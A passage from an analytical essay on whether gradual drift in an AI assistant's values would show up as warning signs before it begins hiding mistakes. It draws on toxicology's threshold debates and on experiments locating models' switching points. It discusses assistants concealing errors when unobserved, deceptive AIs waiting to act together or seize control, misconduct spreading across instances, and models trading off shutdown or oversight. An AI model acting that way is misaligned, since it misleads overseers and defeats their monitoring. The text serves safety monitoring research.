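Peng and colleagues also scored the size of the basin by averaging safety over many random parameter changes. Their four models had nearly the same aggregate rates, each complying with no more than 2.5% of 520 harmful requests, but their basin scores differed. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with higher scores need more harmful training data before their safety breaks down. A team can therefore roughly estimate the gap before any drift begins.

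### A common factor nobody has measured

Thresholds can also cluster because they share an ingredient. Write

t_i = C + e_i,

where C is the same in every situation and e_i is particular to situation i. C is a *common factor*, one underlying variable that moves the thresholds of many situations together. It might be a general aversion to deceit that training instilled to some unknown degree, or a single criterion for acting that the model applies everywhere.

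Suppose the team doesn't know C, and its best guess about any one threshold is the logistic curve with center 1.0 and spread 0.1. The team then forecasts an aggregate rate of 1% in week 14 and 50% in week 60. If the e_i have a spread of only 0.005, nearly all the uncertainty is about C. The forecast is still correct as an average over the possible values of C, but no assistant will follow it. The actual rate will rise from 1% to 50% in 2.3 weeks, at a time that depends on C. There is about a one-in-ten chance that the rate passes 50% before week 38 and the same chance that it does so after week 82. The forecast of 1% in week 14 therefore means a 1% chance that the assistant is already hiding most of its mistakes by that week.

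Pooling data can produce the same illusion. If a developer measures thresholds in 100 models, each with its own C, and plots the results together, the curve rises gently even if each model changes abruptly.

A common factor removes most of the warning only if it accounts for most of the variance in thresholds. If C accounts for a share ρ (rho) of that variance, and the e_i keep the logistic shape, the lead time is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The 46-week lead time falls to 32 weeks when C accounts for half the variance, 14.5 weeks at 90%, and 4.6 weeks at 99%.

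A team can also measure C by fine-tuning a copy of the model in the feared direction until decisions start to flip. When the e_i lie close together, a handful of situations is enough to locate C, so the clustering that ruins the forecast makes this measurement easy. The method depends on the fine-tuning resembling the drift that would happen in use, and the results on harmful directions are a reason to doubt that it always will.

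C may also change over time. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, model people who choose between two options according to personal inclination, pressure from others, and public information, a common factor that reaches everyone equally and varies over time. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent is the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Peng and colleagues found that removing the default system prompt made models less safe, and that Llama 2's original prompt made all of the models they tested safer. In the worked example, a prompt edit that lowered C by 0.2 in week 20 would raise the rate from 1.8% to 12% overnight, even with widely spread e_i. Drift alone would have taken another 20 weeks to produce the same increase.

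### Flips that cause more flips

So far, one flip has had no effect on the next. Suppose instead that each hidden mistake makes the assistant slightly readier to hide others, perhaps because it rereads its own notes and finds that this is how it usually handles mistakes. If A is the aggregate rate and k is the strength of the feedback, the effective weight is w + kA, and the rate must satisfy

A = F(w + kA).

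*Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) analyzes this equation for crowds, using a model physicists first built for magnets. Among N decisions, one flip raises A by 1/N, which raises the effective weight by k/N. That interval contains about N × f × k/N = kf thresholds, where f is the density of thresholds at the effective weight. Each flip therefore causes kf more on average, and each of those causes another kf. While kf is below 1, the chain dies out after about 1 / (1 − kf) flips in total. Once kf reaches 1, the chain sustains itself, and the aggregate rate jumps even though w has barely moved.

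A jump therefore becomes possible when k exceeds 1 divided by the peak density. For logistic thresholds the peak density is 1/(4s), so the condition is

k > 4s.

In the worked example, s is 0.1 and the critical value of k is 0.4. If thresholds are more spread out, it takes stronger feedback to cause a jump.

| Feedback strength k | Rate passes 1% | Rate passes 10% | Rate passes 50% | Lead from 1% to 50% |
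|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | week 14 | week 38 | week 60 | 46 weeks |
| 0.2 | week 14 | week 36 | week 50 | 36 weeks |
| 0.4 | week 14 | week 34 | week 40 | 26 weeks |
| 0.6 | week 13 | week 32 | week 34, in a jump from 21% to 96% | 21 weeks |

The early weeks look almost the same in every row. Few thresholds lie near the effective weight when the rate is 1%, so even with k = 0.6 each flip causes only about 0.06 more flips. When the rate reaches 10%, each flip causes 0.54 more. A team that projected the curve from its readings at 1% and 2%, as in the earlier forecast, would expect the rate to reach 50% around week 55, but the jump comes in week 34.

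Reversing the jump is harder than preventing it because the high rate, once reached, keeps the effective weight up. With k = 0.6, w has to fall by about 0.08, or eight weeks' worth of drift, before the rate drops back to a low level. Bouchaud describes the same effect in the collapse of trust between people, where trust returns only when conditions are much better than they were when it collapsed.

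*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists several ways one instance of a model could influence others. It might leave traces of bad behavior in a shared codebase that other instances pick up and continue, or it might tamper with memory files or system prompts. Future systems may add further routes, such as memory stored as numbers instead of text and training that continues during use. Training a model on its own outputs also spreads bad behavior if those outputs include cases where it hid a mistake. The post's real-world example is the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research considers it quite unlikely that ambitious, harmful goals would spread in these ways among current models, which it judges too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

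Michard and Bouchaud looked for this kind of feedback in data on people. If populations differed only in how varied their members were, a change that took half as long would have twice the peak rate. Near the critical feedback strength, their model predicts a peak rate only about 1.6 times as high. Falling birth rates in European countries, the spread of cell phones, and the fading of applause in concert halls all came close to this prediction, though some applause stopped all at once. Crime statistics from US states were inconclusive. A team watching one assistant can't run this test, because it requires comparing many populations and the team has only one curve.

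A more practical test would be to run two copies on the same work and regularly clear the memory of one. If the copy with the cleared memory hides fewer mistakes, feedback is probably contributing. This test wouldn't detect feedback through training. To detect that, researchers would need to compare versions trained with and without the assistant's own outputs.

How quickly memory fades also matters. Bouchaud considers a single person who makes the same choice repeatedly and finds each option more attractive the more often they have chosen it. If the influence of past choices fades fast enough (faster than the inverse square of the time elapsed), the person sticks with one option for a long time but eventually switches. This corrects an earlier prediction that a strong enough habit would lock the person into one option permanently. The result is somewhat reassuring for assistants with short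 memories, but the time between switches grows exponentially with the strength of the habit and could easily outlast a deployment. The result also may not apply to an assistant that writes thousands of decisions a day into one shared memory, because such an assistant resembles a crowd more than a single person.

The memory's contents may also matter. In *Collective Decision Dynamics in the Presence of External Drivers*, Bassett, Alderson and Carlson (2012) simulated people deciding whether to evacuate before a disaster. When people could see whether their neighbors had left but not how worried they were, the timing of the evacuation became highly variable and hard to predict. Similarly, an assistant's notes usually record what it did but not how close the decision was.

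Feedback can also make the change more gradual. If people find hidden mistakes and correct the assistant, each flip lowers the effective weight and k is negative. At k = −0.2, the lead time from 1% to 50% grows from 46 weeks to 56. In Bouchaud's model, enough randomness in individual choices also removes the jump, for the same reason that a wider spread of thresholds does.

*Tri-critical behavior in rupture induced by disorder*, by Andersen, Sornette and Leung, analyzes a physical version of the problem, in which parallel fibers share a load equally and the rest take on the share of any fiber that breaks. Suppose the weakest fiber can hold a load of 1 and the strongest 1.5, with the others spread evenly between them. Nothing breaks until the load per fiber reaches 1, and then the entire bundle snaps. If the strongest can hold 3, a quarter of the fibers break as the load per original fiber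 rises from 1 to 1.125, and then the rest fail together. With an even spread, some fibers break early only if the range of strengths is wider than the strength of the weakest fiber. The gap between zero and the weakest fiber's strength can therefore combine with the feedback from load sharing to remove the early breaks that would warn of failure, though neither would remove them alone.

*An Introduction to Breakdown Phenomena in Disordered Systems* qualifies this result. In the fiber model, breaks speed up before the collapse if the distribution of strengths is smooth, even if it is narrow. For failure to come without this acceleration, the distribution also needs a sharp edge or a similar irregularity. If training piled thresholds up at 0.9, they would form such an edge. Real materials seem to follow the general pattern. *Statistical Physics of Rupture in Heterogeneous Media* cites 1969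 experiments by Mogi in which more varied materials gave stronger and more useful signs of approaching rupture.

### One condition behind many decisions

Much misconduct pays only if nobody stops it. An assistant that takes this into account might discount the benefit of hiding a mistake by q, its estimated chance of getting away with it, and hide only when

q × w × c > h.

The threshold is then h / (q × c), so a single estimate scales every threshold. With q = 0.25, the thresholds in the worked example center on 4.0 with a spread of 0.4. In week 50, w is 0.9 and the assistant hides about one mistake in 2,300. If it then learns that nobody reads its reports, q rises to 1, the thresholds center on 1.0 again, and the share of mistakes it hides rises to 27% within the same week. The same discovery in week 14 would have raised that share only to 1%. A low q keeps the share small but doesn't stop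 the drift, so the later q rises, the larger the jump.

AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah argued over a more dramatic version of this in 2020. Hubinger expected AI systems deployed around the same time to be very similar. If they were deceptive, they could all wait and act together once nobody could undo the result, so there would probably be no earlier incident to learn from. Shah replied that this would require a sudden jump in the systems' collective abilities. If those abilities grew gradually, he argued, some system would misjudge its chances and get caught, or would expect its developers to replace it and try a plan that probably wouldn't work. He added that people constantly deceive one another without waiting until they can take over the world, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

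Daniel Kokotajlo thought gradual growth in an AI's abilities didn't guarantee a serious warning. Seizing control, deceiving people, and judging whether an attempt would succeed are separate abilities. Even if all three grow gradually, a system that gains the ability to seize control last won't try until it is likely to win. Kokotajlo compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain never sees a failed attempt.

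Shah accepted that this was plausible for attempts to take over the world but still expected lesser incidents first. Assuming that progress was gradual and the problem was still unsolved, Shah gave a 90% chance of an incident comparable to an ordinary crime, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs. Shah gave a 60% chance of major damage and a 20% chance of a failed takeover attempt. Hubinger still expected no harmful case of deception in real use beforehand. Kokotajlo thought lesser incidents were likely but doubted that they would make institutions much more careful.

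How tightly a single system's thresholds cluster depends in large part on how many separate conditions govern its choices. Misreporting a test, moving a little money and disabling a monitor succeed under different circumstances. A system that judges each act by its own chance of success will start doing them at different times, and Shah's lesser incidents will appear. But if the system treats any exposure as a threat to one larger plan, all of its misconduct, minor and serious, depends on the same judgment. Its record then stays clean until that judgment changes, so the clean record is poor evidence about w.

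A Redwood Research post makes a similar point about the argument that the next deployment should go without incident because past ones did. The post calls this argument somewhat reasonable if the deployments are similar, but notably weaker when the new model is more capable. A misaligned system may not try anything until it has a good opportunity, so attempts could be concentrated where they are likely to succeed.

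The strongest reply to the waiting argument seems to be that many bad motives give a model no reason to wait. Redwood Research notes that a system whose aims concern only the current task may take more risks, because it has no later chance. Hiding a mistake is an example. The assistant has to decide whether to mention the unrun test when it hands over the code, and it gains nothing by waiting. *preparing for a warning shot* adds that developers retrain and replace models often, so even a model with longer-term aims might act early and clumsily before it loses the chance. A model with uneven abilities is also more likely to overestimate itself. A reader's comment under the post counts a recent security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a warning of this kind.

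A team can detect a shared condition by making it appear to hold. For example, it could tell the assistant that nobody will review a batch of reports, then review them. Some of the *DecepEval* tests come close to this by giving the agent an opportunity to deceive. But an assistant that recognizes the test will conclude that somebody is watching, so its estimate of q will stay low.

### When the gravest decision flips early

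The warning can fail even without this clustering. A grave decision can have a low threshold if reporting has a large enough downside, as in the earlier case of the wrong dose. Both h and c tend to rise with the stakes, and the order in which decisions flip depends on which rises faster.

Suppose that one mistake in 1,000 is grave, and that the downside of reporting a grave mistake is ten times that of reporting an ordinary one, but the assistant gives the dishonesty of hiding it only six times the weight. Its threshold is then 0.6 times the ordinary one, so the thresholds for grave mistakes center on 0.6 with a spread of 0.06. The assistant hides 27% of its grave mistakes by week 14, when the aggregate rate passes 1%, and half of them by week 20. The hidden grave mistakes add less than 0.03 percentage points to the aggregate rate in week 14, so someone looking only at the chart would see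 a smooth curve that will keep rising for most of a year.

If developers train hardest on the gravest cases, h should be higher where the stakes are highest, and those decisions should flip last. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this. In their Llama and Qwen models, safety survived random parameter changes about as well as basic language ability did, and better than coding. In their Mistral model, safety withstood only much smaller changes than basic ability did, so someone waiting for general performance to drop would have noticed too late. The order also depends on the direction of change. When they fine-tuned Qwen on harmful examples, refusals collapsed first, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. An average over all of those tests would have changed only a little, even though refusals mattered most.

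Developers also constantly test whether assistants refuse harmful requests. Fewer test whether an assistant will admit to a mistake that has put an entire ward's schedule at risk, and training can't raise a threshold in a situation nobody thought to include.

Counting grave decisions separately solves part of the problem, but random checks rarely find them. A team that checks 300 mistakes a week will see a grave one about once every three weeks. If 10% of the grave decisions have flipped, the team must check 30 of them to have a 95% chance of catching at least one flip, by the 3/p rule, and finding those 30 takes about 30,000 random checks. Constructing grave cases and testing them directly is much less work, provided that the team knows which cases are grave and the assistant treats the constructed ones as real.

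| Condition | Effect on the 46-week lead in the worked example | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training lifts low thresholds to a common safe distance | 10 weeks, with 27% of decisions flipping almost at once | The model's confidence in the right option falls while its choices stay the same |
| Thresholds share an unknown common factor | 14.5 weeks if the factor accounts for 90% of the variance; 2.3 weeks if it accounts for nearly all of it | In a copy pushed by fine-tuning, unrelated decisions flip at nearly the same point |
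| Each flip raises the effective weight | 21 weeks, ending in a jump from 21% to 96% (k = 0.6) | A copy whose memory the team regularly clears has a lower rate |
| Misconduct waits for one shared condition | None: the rate goes from 0.04% to 27% within week 50 | The rate jumps when a test makes the condition appear to hold |
| Grave decisions have low thresholds | 6 weeks from an aggregate rate of 1% until half of the grave decisions have flipped | A separate count of grave decisions rises before the aggregate rate does |

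## The same inference in toxicology

Toxicologists have argued for decades over what varied thresholds imply about a population. The dose of a poison corresponds to w, each person or animal corresponds to a decision situation, and an individual's threshold is the dose at which it falls ill or dies. Toxicologists can count responses at high doses, but they also want to know how many individuals respond at doses far too low to test. Similarly, a team hoping to catch an AI's drift early needs to know how many decisions flip at small values of w.

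### Each beetle has its own lethal dose

When experimenters give batches of insects increasing doses of a poison and plot the percentage killed against the dose, the points usually form an S. Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, explained the S by variation among the insects. Each insect has an *individual lethal dose*, the smallest amount that will kill it, so a given dose kills every insect whose lethal dose is at or below it. The percentage killed is therefore a cumulative share of thresholds, like an AI's aggregate rate. Toxicologists call the spread of individual lethal doses the *tolerance distribution*.

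An experimenter usually can't find one insect's exact lethal dose, only whether a particular dose was enough. So Bliss converted the percentage killed at each dose into a distance from the mean of a normal distribution. If 38 of 40 beetles die, the kill is 95%, and 95% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If 20 of 40 die at a lower dose, that dose should lie at the mean. Bliss added 5 to each distance to avoid negative numbers, called the results *probits*, and plotted them against the doses. If tolerances were normally distributed, the points would fall on a straight line. They nearly always curved when plotted against the dose itself, but were straight against its logarithm in most of the cases tested. Tolerances therefore seemed to vary by ratios, with about as many beetles surviving twice the typical lethal dose as dying from half of it.

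Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, credits J. H. Gaddum and Bliss with the method, which works for any response that either happens or doesn't. Even death doesn't always fit this description clearly, and Finney mentions that people who work with insects have often struggled to decide exactly when one is dead.

Probits describe the middle of the distribution well, but a batch of 40 beetles reveals little about the lower tail, because one death is already 2.5% of the batch. The problem is greater for cancer. *Dose-response relationship and low dose extrapolation in chemical carcinogenesis* (Lutz, 1990) notes that an animal study can detect an increase in tumors only if it is at least a few percent, whereas a "virtually safe" dose often means one extra tumor per million people. Estimating such a dose therefore requires extrapolating across four or five orders of magnitude.

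### The dispute over low doses

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traditionally made this extrapolation in two ways. For most carcinogens, it assumed that risk falls in proportion to the dose, down to zero. For other poisons, it assumed a threshold below which there is no harm. In April 2007, the EPA and Johns Hopkins University brought 17 experts together in Baltimore to reconsider these assumptions. According to *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* (White, Cote and colleagues, 2008), almost all of them preferred to assume a linear response with no threshold for both carcinogens and other poisons, unless good evidence supported something else. A small minority had reservations, because the body can repair some damage.

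According to the workshop report, individuals may have thresholds, but three features of a large population "smooth and linearize" the overall curve and hide those thresholds: people vary in sensitivity, some already have the disease or are developing it, and other exposures have already started the same disease processes. White and colleagues cite large studies of ozone, fine particles, lead, secondhand smoke and radiation, which show no evident threshold even though the underlying biology includes nonlinear steps.

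The claim about variation goes back to Lutz. If everyone were equally sensitive, the population curve would be a single vertical step. A gene that divides people into a sensitive group and a resistant one would make two steps. As more genes and habits affect sensitivity, the curve flattens, and with infinitely many it becomes a straight line. Lutz sketched this but did not derive it, and said that no real population could reach the limit.

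Rhomberg (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, replied that variation broadens the curve without straightening it. Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, later explained that this is because influences on sensitivity tend to multiply. If differences in uptake change a chemical's effect threefold and differences in metabolism change it fivefold, together they change it fifteenfold. Multiplying influences is the same as adding their logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends toward a normal curve. Tolerances should therefore be *lognormal*, meaning normal on a logarithmic scale, as Bliss's plots suggested.

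They also object that the observed curve is already the tolerance distribution, so it makes no sense to add variation to it again as an outside influence. This objection seems right within one population, but it is weaker when the curve comes from laboratory animals and the question is about people, who may vary much more.

Replying to the 2009 letter, Burke, Dominici and colleagues (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Non-Cancer Responses*, denied that variation and background disease merely make the curve shallower. They relied mainly on the air pollution data. Rhomberg had attributed the missing thresholds to narrow ranges of exposure and imprecise measurement, and Burke and colleagues replied that statistical methods can detect a threshold even when measurement error is extreme. They conceded that uncertainty grows the further one extrapolates below the data. They also quoted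 an earlier judgment that low-dose linearity is "speculative" but reasonable for protecting public health where no evidence contradicts it.

The 2011 article challenges those data. It describes simulations in which everyone had the same strict threshold, but researchers estimated each person's exposure from outdoor monitors, with errors as large as those in real studies. The resulting curves looked linear. In one of the studies that Burke and colleagues cited, the method led to the wrong choice of a linear model over a threshold model between 10% and 48% of the time, depending on the conditions. Straight lines in pollution studies are therefore weaker evidence of a linear response than the workshop report suggests.

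The remaining argument concerns background disease. If a poison speeds up a process that already makes some people ill, other people are presumably close to illness, and the slightest extra dose will make a few of them ill. Rhomberg and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that its conditions usually hold. People's tolerances would have to extend down to zero, the poison would have to act through the same process as the existing disease, and the body would have to let even tiny disturbances through. They compare this to assuming that a millionth of a gram of aspirin would give somebody internal bleeding.

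### Four populations that look alike at high doses

Part of the trouble is the word "linear." Rhomberg and colleagues define low-dose linearity as a curve that already has a positive slope at zero dose, so that a small dose adds risk roughly in proportion to its size. A curve can be gradual, or have no threshold, without being linear in this sense.

The four invented populations below show the difference. In each, about half the people respond at a dose of 100 and roughly a tenth at a dose of 20.

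| Dose | Tolerances evenly spread from 0 to 200 | Lognormal tolerances | Tolerances evenly spread on a log scale from 13 to 748 | Lognormal tolerances plus a background exposure of 5 (extra cases only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 50 | 25% | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.09% | 0 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.00004% | 0 | 0.08% |

An experiment on 50 subjects at a dose of 50 would produce between 12 and 17 responses on average in all four populations, too close to tell the populations apart. But at a dose of 0.2, the lognormal population has one response in 2.7 million people, while the evenly spread population has one in 1,000.

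The population with tolerances from 13 to 748 shows most clearly why one should not infer too much from a wide spread. Its most resistant member can tolerate 56 times the dose that its most sensitive member can, and its response curve rises gradually, yet nobody responds to a dose below 13. The lognormal population has no such minimum, but reducing the dose from 2 to 0.2 reduces its risk by a factor of about 2,500, whereas a linear response would reduce it by a factor of ten.

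When influences multiply, adding more of them increases the variation but doesn't produce Lutz's straight line either. If the lognormal spread doubles on the logarithmic scale, 26% of people respond at a dose of 20, 6% at 2 and 0.7% at 0.2. The first tenfold cut in dose now reduces the risk by only a factor of four, and the second by a factor of nine. If the spread grew without limit, half the population would respond to any dose, however small.

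Lutz's later work also points away from it. In *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility*, Lutz, Lutz and Andersen start with chemical damage that rises in proportion to dose. When they combine this damage with an S-shaped tolerance distribution, the number of cases also follows an S-shaped curve.

Background exposure restores something close to linearity. With an existing exposure equivalent to 5 units, a tenfold cut in the added dose, from 2 to 0.2, reduces the extra cases by a factor of about 11. The tolerances are the same as in the lognormal population without background exposure, but the added dose now starts on a part of the curve that is already rising. So Rhomberg was right about variation on its own, but the workshop's conclusion can still hold for a poison that adds to a process already making people ill. Biological evidence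 is needed to tell whether a given poison does this.

Crump (2016), in *Bogen's Critique of Linear-No-Threshold Default Assumptions*, reaches a similar conclusion despite having helped introduce the background argument in the 1970s. Crump outlines a general proof that if every individual's risk curve is flat at zero dose, the population's curve is too. Variation can remove the population's threshold if some individual thresholds come arbitrarily close to zero, but it can't make the response linear.

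The population with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 200 looks like a counterexample, since each person has a threshold and yet the overall curve is straight. The proof averages the slopes of the individual curves at zero dose, and that step can fail when the curves are abrupt jumps. With all-or-nothing thresholds, the population's slope at zero is the density of thresholds there. The overall curve can be a straight line only if thresholds are spread evenly down to zero, and variation alone gives no reason to expect that.

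Crump adds that slight changes in the assumptions bring linearity back, and that no dose-response data can rule out either a threshold or a linear response at low enough doses. Bogen (2017) published a rebuttal, *Linear‐No‐Threshold Default Assumptions are Unwarranted for Cytotoxic Endpoints*, but Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023) still state in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* that a spread of individual thresholds produces a linear response at low doses.

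### What carries over to an AI's decisions

For an AI, the current value weight, w, corresponds to zero dose, and the low-dose question is whether any thresholds lie just above it. An assistant's thresholds could cover a huge range and still leave a gap there, like the gap below 13 in the table. Many poisons have such a gap because the body can absorb small disturbances, and training by correction can create one for an AI.

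The background argument also carries over. If an assistant already hides some mistakes because of how it weighs finishing a task against honesty, its present w is probably in a region where thresholds are fairly common, and a little more drift should flip more decisions right away. As in toxicology, the main condition is that the existing cases have the same cause as the new ones. Coding agents' unfaithful reports, for example, don't show that thresholds are close by if many of those reports were honest errors.

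So a team has to measure the lower tail of the threshold distribution. According to Lutz and colleagues, asking how many people respond at a low dose amounts to asking who the most susceptible individual is. When they fitted lognormal curves to the middle 95% of several calculated dose-response curves, the fits predicted too few cases at low doses for some curves and too many for others.

Even careful estimates of the tail are very uncertain. *A unified probabilistic framework for dose–response assessment of human health effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) estimated the doses at which 1% of people would show an effect of a given size, with 90% confidence intervals that spanned a 40- to 60-fold range. Nielsen and colleagues describe a later study, led by Chiu, of more than 600 chemicals. It estimated the risk at the EPA's *reference doses*, the daily amounts that the agency considers unlikely to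 cause appreciable harm. Most estimates were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the highest was 62%.

Nielsen and colleagues also note that data on human variation come mostly from healthy adults and largely leave out the people most likely to respond first. A team would make the same mistake if it estimated an assistant's thresholds only from the routine tasks its developers had trained it on most.

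The comparison is limited because people's tolerances are largely separate. A heat wave or a shared pollutant may weaken many people at once, but nothing changes everyone's tolerance overnight. A study of 10,000 people therefore samples 10,000 mostly independent tolerances, whereas an assistant's decisions in 10,000 situations all depend on the same parameters, and a single round of training can move every threshold together. This also weakens the case for assuming a lognormal distribution of thresholds. In the report-or-hide example, each threshold is a ratio, h/c, and many independent influences on h and c would tend to make the thresholds lognormal. But those influences aren't independent if one training process shaped the assistant's aversion to every kind of lie.

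Toxicologists also know the dose they give, whereas nobody can observe an assistant's w. But Bliss could not retest a beetle after it died, so he had to infer the tolerance distribution from batches of different insects. AI researchers can test copies of the same model in the same situation as often as they like, changing the strength of one consideration each time, and find its threshold directly.

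## Measuring where a model's choices switch

Changing the prompt can show how far a decision is from flipping without any change to the model. In the report-or-hide example, where the assistant hides its mistake when w × c > h, suppose an experimenter keeps w and h fixed and makes reporting more costly. The assistant switches to hiding when the cost reaches

c* = h / w.

At the usual cost, c, the decision's threshold is h/c, which equals w × (c*/c). So if the assistant starts hiding a mistake when the cost of reporting it doubles, it should also start hiding that mistake if the cost stays at c and w doubles instead.

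This calculation assumes that the model has a steady w, that it really weighs c against h, and that drift would change only w. Experiments on fixed models can test the first two assumptions, and the results are mixed.

### Whether models have stable weights

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, and each question appeared in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues then gave every outcome a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favors it, with a mean μ and a variance σ². They chose the values that best fitted the answers under the formula

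P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The model is equally likely to pick either outcome when the two means are equal, and small variances make the switch between them sharp.

This formula fitted larger models better. Circular preferences, in which a model favors x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

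The same method can locate a threshold. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to five years later, and estimated the later sum at which each model was equally likely to choose either. The main analysis leaves out models whose answers were too inconsistent to yield a usable curve. The fits also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny favoring any country when asked outright.

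These utilities predict other choices of the same type very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four groups of outcomes, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. But they found almost no effect of these utilities on how well a model worked. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

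The models could have done better work, because urging them to try hard improved quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They also responded to who the sponsor was. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. So a weight measured by asking a model to choose between two outcomes may not be the weight that guides its work. This makes such questions a problem for monitoring drift, because decisions about reporting a mistake arise in the middle of a task. The measured weight could drift while the assistant's conduct stayed the same, or stay constant while its conduct got worse.

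### Searching for the switching point

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) looked for thresholds in decisions an assistant might make for its user. The researchers told six models that the user could earn a sum between €0.10 and €1,000 by waiting, walking, going hungry or accepting a painful electric shock, and asked whether to take the offer. Most models switched sharply from refusing to accepting as the payment rose. The paper defines a model's price as the payment it would accept half the time.

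| Model | Wait 60 minutes | Walk 5 km | Wait 60 minutes for food | Shock at 50% of pain tolerance | Highest price ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 | 28 |
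| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 | over 10,000 |

These prices give a rough idea of how drift would flip each model's decisions. Suppose GPT-4o is offered €10 for each inconvenience, and the weight it gives money relative to comfort slowly rises. It already accepts the ordinary wait. If twice the money counts twice as much, it would start accepting the walk when the weight had risen 2.2-fold, the delayed meal at 2.3-fold and the shock at 15-fold. Llama's four prices are closer together, so the same drift would flip its decisions over a narrower range of weights.

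The prices also depend on wording. For the 60-minute wait, Mixtral's price was €0.55 when the prompt asked it to reason first and €31.98 when the appointment was with a doctor. Llama's price stayed between €0.92 and €0.96 in every English version but exceeded €1,000 in Chinese. Users phrase requests in many ways, so this sensitivity spreads out the thresholds. However, the first decisions to flip might then be those with a particular phrasing, not necessarily the least harmful ones.

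Some choices didn't follow a single threshold. DeepSeek, for example, tended to turn down payments for waiting when the amount was a round €10, €100 or €1,000. Most of the models also refused or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, apparently because an offer with no catch looked suspicious.

Thresholds were harder to find when the consequences fell on the model itself. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could choose 1, 2 or 3 points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion, reduced computing power or more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time instead. They collected 50 answers at each of the 11 intensities. By their count, 31.3% of the 48 combinations of model and consequence had a statistically reliable switching point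 within the range, and 54.2% showed no detectable trade-off.

When a model had switching points, they often differed between penalties. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped taking the 3 points at an intensity of about 0.5 for shutdown, 1.1 for deletion, 5.2 for restricted capabilities and 8.5 for oversight. It isn't clear how much of this is real variation in thresholds, because an intensity of 5 for deletion isn't necessarily equivalent to an intensity of 5 for oversight. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any prospect of deletion, but never did so for shutdown, even at full intensity. A flat response like the one to shutdown could mean that the threshold is far beyond the tested range or that the model isn't weighing the penalty at all.

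Mikaelson and colleagues classified 45.8% of the combinations as unstable, but this probably overstates how erratic the models were. A response counted as gradual or as a clean switch only if it moved in the same direction at every step. With 50 answers per intensity, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, so chance alone can produce a reversal. GPT-4o's choices under threat of deletion ranged from 0 to 100%, yet they fell into the "weak" and "unstable" categories.

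A clear threshold doesn't prove that a model is weighing the consequences either. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, and people often reject low offers as unfair. In an altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40. Bin Tareaf gave 12 models the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of rules.

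Only the model with reasoning training had a threshold that matched the payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-14B's threshold rose only partway, from 25 to 33, while Qwen2.5-14B's moved in the wrong direction, from 33 to 10. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40. Qwen3-32B developed a threshold of 30 in the altered game, close to the level at which people usually reject unfair offers, so it may have been repeating a pattern from its training data.

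If a threshold comes from a memorized pattern, it won't necessarily move when the payoffs change or w drifts. The threshold argument would then apply poorly to that decision. Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger models may respond to payoffs more reliably. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence from a different decision, whether to answer a question or abstain. It models this choice using the confidence level the instructions require, the model's own confidence and the difficulty of the question. The required level at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain varies from question to question, as it must for the threshold argument to apply.

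### One criterion for many questions

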